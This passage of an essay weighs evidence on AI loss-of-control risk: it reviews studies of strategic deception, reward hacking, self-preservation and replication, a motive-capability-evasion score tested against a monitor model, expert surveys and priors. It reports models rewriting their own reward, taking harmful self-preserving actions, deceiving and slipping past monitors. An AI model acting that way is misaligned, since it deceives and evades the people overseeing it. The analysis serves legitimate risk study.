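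| How much agents gain by cooperating | Partly measured | Results for groups of up to 16 agents, on other tasks |
| Number of agents | Extrapolated | Epoch AI's estimate for one company in 2025, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million digital workers |
| When AI will do everything better than people | Extrapolated | Researchers' answers point to 2042 or 2098, depending on the question |
| Relative capability against people with AI tools | Extrapolated | No direct test; the nearest is chess with missing pieces |
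| Misaligned share of future agents | Guessed | None |
| Decisiveness of a contest between AI and humans | Guessed | None |
| How a misaligned AI would value peace | Guessed | None |

The guessed inputs strongly affect the results. In the earlier example of an AI side half as strong as the human side, raising decisiveness from 1 to 4 cut the AI side's chance of winning from 33% to 6%, and we have no experimental evidence for which value is closer to the truth.

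The extrapolated inputs can be almost as uncertain. According to Portfolio, researchers expect an even chance by 2042 that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. The dates are 56 years apart even though occupations consist of tasks, and the people who ran the survey don't know why. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this sensitivity to wording among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. Another is that researchers who are optimistic about their field may be more likely to end up in the sample.

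### What the experiments found

Uuk and colleagues read published accounts of how AI could escape control and listed eight properties such an AI would need. They picked 19 studies of these properties from before September 2025. Three of the researchers graded each study on whether it measured what it was supposed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result was likely to hold outside the experiment.

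Some studies covered several properties, so there were 25 assessments in all. In the table, *goal misgeneralization* means learning a goal that fits the training but leads to bad behavior later. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to reward. *Situational awareness* is an AI's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it.

| Property | Assessments for and against | Judgment | Main gap |
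|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 and 0 | Weakly plausible | Mostly coding and other technical tasks |
| Autonomous replication | 1 and 1 | Speculative | No test of the whole process |
| Goal misgeneralization | 1 and 0 | Weakly plausible | The behavior may be random |
| Persuasion | 2 and 0 | Weakly plausible | Controlled conditions |
| Reward hacking | 2 and 0 | Weakly plausible | Special training or prompts |
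| Self-preservation | 2 and 0 | Weakly plausible | Staged emergencies |
| Situational awareness | 3 and 3 | Weakly implausible | AI may have memorized the test |
| Strategic deception | 6 and 1 | Weakly plausible | Experimenters often supplied the goal |

"Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence, not a low probability. Only one of the 25 assessments received a stronger grade, and it was for evidence against situational awareness. No study got the top grade for how well its results apply outside the experiment.

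Strategic deception has the most evidence, but much of it comes from experiments in which researchers gave an AI a goal and tested whether it would deceive people to reach it. These experiments show that AI can deceive, but not how often ordinary training produces an AI with a goal of its own that it wants to hide. A modeler needs that frequency to estimate the misaligned share. Uuk and colleagues focused on what AI systems are able to do because there is much less research on what they are inclined to do.

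One reward-hacking experiment came closer. Researchers trained AI models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. A few of the models then rewrote their own reward without being trained to, and further training did not get rid of the behavior. But it happened in fewer than 1% of trials, after training that might never occur in practice. The attack on Hugging Face came too late for the review, but it is better evidence on this point because nobody staged it.

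To test self-preservation, researchers put 16 leading AI models in emergencies where a model could protect its goal only by doing something harmful. Some did so, but they may have been treating the scenario as a puzzle to solve or playing a role. Neither self-preservation study tested whether an AI would hide its abilities or gather resources long before anyone threatened it, even though the most dangerous AI in the decision models is one that cooperates until its chances improve.

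One input to the population model is the chance that an agent succeeds in adding more agents. One of the two replication studies found that AI could do much of the work, and the other found that it fell short on necessary steps. Neither study had agents obtain computing power, avoid detection and keep going without help, so there is no measured value for this input yet.

The grades depend partly on who gives them. A stricter grader would rate six of the eight properties speculative, and a more generous one would rate agency and strategic deception highly plausible. The sample probably overrepresents striking results, because Uuk and colleagues preferred influential studies, and studies that find no deception attract less attention. On the other hand, the newest systems in the sample date from mid-2025, and AI has become much more capable since.

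The review leaves out gradual loss of control. It also gives no overall probability, because nobody has a validated model of how the eight properties combine. Some of the missing evidence may never exist, because the most realistic way to test whether an AI would escape is to give it a real chance to, which no responsible researcher would do.

### A score that multiplies three factors

Huang and colleagues did try to combine the properties. They took their idea from theories of crime, in which harmful behavior requires a motive, the ability to act on it, and weak control. Their score is

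loss-of-control score = M × C × E

where *M* measures misaligned motives such as power-seeking, *C* measures capabilities that could do harm, and *E* measures the ability to evade monitoring. Each is an average of test results between 0 and 1. A model with values of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 would score 0.12. The models they tested scored between 0.06 and 0.17.

The test of whether the score predicts anything put 13 AI models through 400 simulated cases, 20 versions of each of 20 scenarios. An AI failed a case if it carried out the harmful action and the monitor, an older model called GPT-4.1, did not detect it.

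Across all combinations of model and scenario, the correlation between score and failure rate was 0.57. (A correlation of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means there is no such trend.) Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in failure rate that the score accounts for, about 32%. Averaging each model's failures over all the scenarios smooths out the peculiarities of each scenario, which raised the correlation to 0.84, or 71% of the variation. But the averaged data have only 13 points, one per model, and a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.95 for the correlation.

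This is a respectable result for a first attempt, but the same team designed both the tests and the scenarios. The team scored each scenario using only the motive, capability and type of evasion it was built around. The correlation may therefore show mostly that an AI that deceives in one test will also deceive in a similar one. It also doesn't show that multiplying the factors is the right way to combine them, since adding them might predict failures about as well. A harder test would be to publish scores for new models before anyone runs them through new scenarios written by someone else.

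Two of the findings are still useful to modelers. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini failed more often, so modelers are right to treat capability and misalignment as separate inputs. But the two inputs can rise together. In three models whose step-by-step reasoning could be switched on and off, switching it on raised the score for misaligned motives by 18% to 33% and usually raised capability too. Multiplying the averages of such inputs gives too low a result, as in the earlier examples.

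The study also disagrees with the October review about situational awareness. Huang and colleagues found it well established, with an average score of 0.71, while Uuk and colleagues leaned against that conclusion. Newer models may explain part of the difference. The tests also differ. Huang and colleagues asked AI to recognize which stage of development a text came from and to find a monitoring program among some files. An AI might do both by reading carefully, without knowing much about itself.

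### How far is a simulation from a takeover?

The simulations provide little evidence of how likely an AI would be to attempt a takeover, and almost none of how likely it would be to succeed. In some of the published examples, the instructions encourage the misbehavior or even call for part of it. A failure in these examples may show that the AI is too obedient, which is a real danger but a different one from an AI with its own plans for the future.

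Success is also much easier in the simulation, where the AI has to get one harmful act past one older model. In a takeover it would have to keep winning against people who knew about it and were using their own AI systems to stop it. Some scenarios include rival AIs, such as a competing program that the AI shuts down to free up memory. But the failure rate only measures how often the AI got away with a harmful act, not who would win a long struggle, so it provides no values for relative capability or decisiveness.

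A score of 0.17 is therefore neither a 17% chance of losing control nor the failure rate in the simulation. Qwen3.5-27B failed 32% of the cases, about twice the highest score any model received.

Huang and colleagues also lowered that failure rate. Extra training aimed at the model's worst motives reduced it from 32% to 25%, telling the monitor which tricks to expect reduced it to 30%, and doing both reduced it to 22%. Even a well-measured input may therefore be too high or too low by the time people deploy the system.

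### What people say when asked directly

An alternative to building a model is to ask people how likely a catastrophe is. The largest such surveys come from AI Impacts, whose methods *FAQ* lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2024 round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

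One question was how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%. Across this and two other versions of the question, 1,489 people answered. Of these, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the 2023 round. The median later doubled to 10%, while the mean rose by only two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when fairly few people change their minds.

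Because the response rate was low, the survey's mean could be far off. If the nine tenths who didn't reply would have said 10% on average, the mean for everyone invited would be about 11% instead of 18%. The sample probably also has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues.

The next table sets these answers beside the results of the models.

| Source | What the figure covers | Estimate |
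|---|---|---|
| Grace's model, 2023 | AI agents with bad goals control the future | 18% |
| Carlsmith's model, 2021 | Catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | 5%, later over 10% |
| Bates's survey, multiplied averages | Similar steps, assuming human-level AI exists | 18.7% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no deadline | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Audience at a Harvard event | Nearly the same question | Median about 50% |

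Grace's 18% nearly matches the researchers' mean, but the survey question also covers disasters that people cause by misusing AI and disasters that involve no agents with goals of their own. Grace also led the surveys, so she knew the 2022 answers when she made up her inputs. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, which probably explains much of its higher figure.

Professional forecasters have been less worried. The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for experts on various dangers and for superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's estimate of extinction from AI this century as nearly 3%, but superforecasters and experts differed by a factor of about ten. Extinction is also a narrower outcome than loss of control.

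Other recent surveys have more alarming results but measure different things. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Damage of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, and Hurricane Katrina caused more than that. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news article, describes an October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers. About 30% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. "Very plausible" is not a probability, and a major risk may never cause harm.

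### Asking 241 language models

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' general question (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). Each model answered five times at each of its reasoning levels. It also gave a 90% range for its estimate and picked the most likely cause from a list of four.

The median answer was 10.0%. The middle 90% of the models' answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers in the 2023 survey. Loss of control over AI was the most likely cause in 88% of the models' answers. Newer models' estimates were no higher than those of older models, but they varied less from model to model.

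The typical estimate rose with the model's price, from 7% for models that cost $0.03 per million input tokens to 13% for those that cost $16. Expensive models tend to be more capable, so their higher estimates may be more accurate. The gap may also just come from training on more of the same articles, or from other differences in training. Letting a model reason for longer barely changed its best guess but raised the top of its range.

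Kauk does not treat the models' answers as independent judgments. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and their training data may well have included the question along with published answers. At least half of the models came out before AI Impacts published its new median of 10% in September 2026, so those models can't have copied it, but many earlier estimates were available to them. A language model's output also may not reflect its beliefs, if it has any. A deceptive model that hoped to take control would have good reason to give a low number.

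### Why agreement proves little

Agreement is good evidence when people reach the same answer independently. If ten people each measure a room and get four meters, the room is probably four meters long, but if nine of them copied the first, there is only one measurement.

A simple formula covers the cases in between. Suppose *n* estimates have errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two of the errors is *r*. Their average is then as accurate as the average of

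1 ÷ (r + (1 − r) ÷ n)

independent estimates. If *r* is 0.5, the 241 language models are worth two independent opinions. If *r* is only 0.1 among the 1,489 researchers, they are worth about ten. These correlations are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones without knowing the true risk. But they show why a survey ten times as large may be hardly any better.

Another test of the estimates is whether they would differ if the real risk were different. If it were 1% or 60%, the language models would have been trained on the same articles, and their estimates would probably still be about 10%. Researchers can at least notice errors in the articles through their own work, but most study narrower questions, and none has seen an AI take over.

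Some of the same people also appear in several sources. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech article, covers interviews with twelve current and former employees of AI companies, including Neel Nanda, Geoffrey Irving and Kokotajlo. Nanda puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high, and Irving puts it at about half. Nanda and Kokotajlo also reviewed Carlsmith's report, and Kokotajlo helped write AI 2027. Treating the reviews, the scenario and the interviews as separate confirmation therefore counts Nanda twice and Kokotajlo three times.

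Forecasts about the nearer future would help, because people could check them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts put the chance at roughly 25% that two more of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. A good record on such questions wouldn't prove that a forecaster is right about a takeover, but no comparable record exists yet.

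### How unlikely was it to begin with?

People who agree about all this evidence can still reach very different conclusions because they have different *priors*, the probabilities they gave a claim before considering the evidence for it. AI Impacts thinks the likelihood of malign AI agents controlling the future depends strongly on one's prior for whether an arbitrary danger could destroy the world. It finds the arguments suggestive but says the burden of proof should be high for such an implausible event.

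To see how much the prior matters, write the probability as odds. Then

odds after the evidence = odds before × strength of the evidence

where strength is how many times more likely we would be to see this evidence if a takeover were coming than if it weren't. For a prior of 1%, the odds are 1 to 99. Evidence with a strength of 20 changes them to 20 to 99, which is a probability of 17%.

| Prior | Evidence of strength 5 | Strength 20 | Strength 100 |
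|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 9% |
| 1% | 5% | 17% | 50% |
| 10% | 36% | 69% | 92% |

A common way to choose a prior is to find a *reference class*, a group of similar cases, and see how often the event happened in it. Some reference classes give very low probabilities. Suppose we count 1,000 important inventions, none of which has taken control of the future from humans. A standard rule for events that have never happened adds one to the number of events and two to the number of cases, which gives 1 in 1,002, or about 0.1%. Our species has survived some 3,000 centuries, so the same rule gives a chance of extinction of about 0.03% per century.

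The evidence from software is similar. AI Impacts points out that people don't generally seem to lose power by owning software that is far better than they are at something. It also notes that the argument that fast change makes the world hard to steer would apply to many other technologies. It allows that those worries may be correct too, but a skeptic can reply that an argument deserves less trust if it would have predicted disaster many times before.

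The usual reply is that AI has no good reference class. None of those 1,000 inventions made plans, copied itself or tried to avoid being switched off. For nearly all of the 3,000 centuries, people had no technology that could kill everyone. And nobody can look back on their own extinction, so we would see the same record of survival even if we had just been lucky.

Other reference classes give a high estimate. Several human species were alive 100,000 years ago, and only ours is left. That is a frightening precedent if AI is more like a new species than a new tool. But AI Impacts doubts that intelligence generally explains which animals dominate, and a handful of species, all products of evolution, is a small sample.

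The lack of a good reference class is a reason to distrust a prior of 0.1%, but it doesn't show that the prior should be high. A reasonable compromise is to give each class some weight. Someone who gives equal weight to a class that suggests 0.1% and one that suggests 20% gets a prior of about 10%. Nearly all of that 10% comes from the second class, so the prior depends mostly on how much weight the comparison with a new species gets.

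Different priors may explain part of the gap between superforecasters and experts, since forecasters often start from how frequently similar things have happened. Strong enough evidence would bring the two groups' estimates together, but the experiments so far are too weak to justify multiplying anyone's odds by 100. People who start at 0.1% and people who start at 10% can therefore look at the same results and reasonably still disagree widely.
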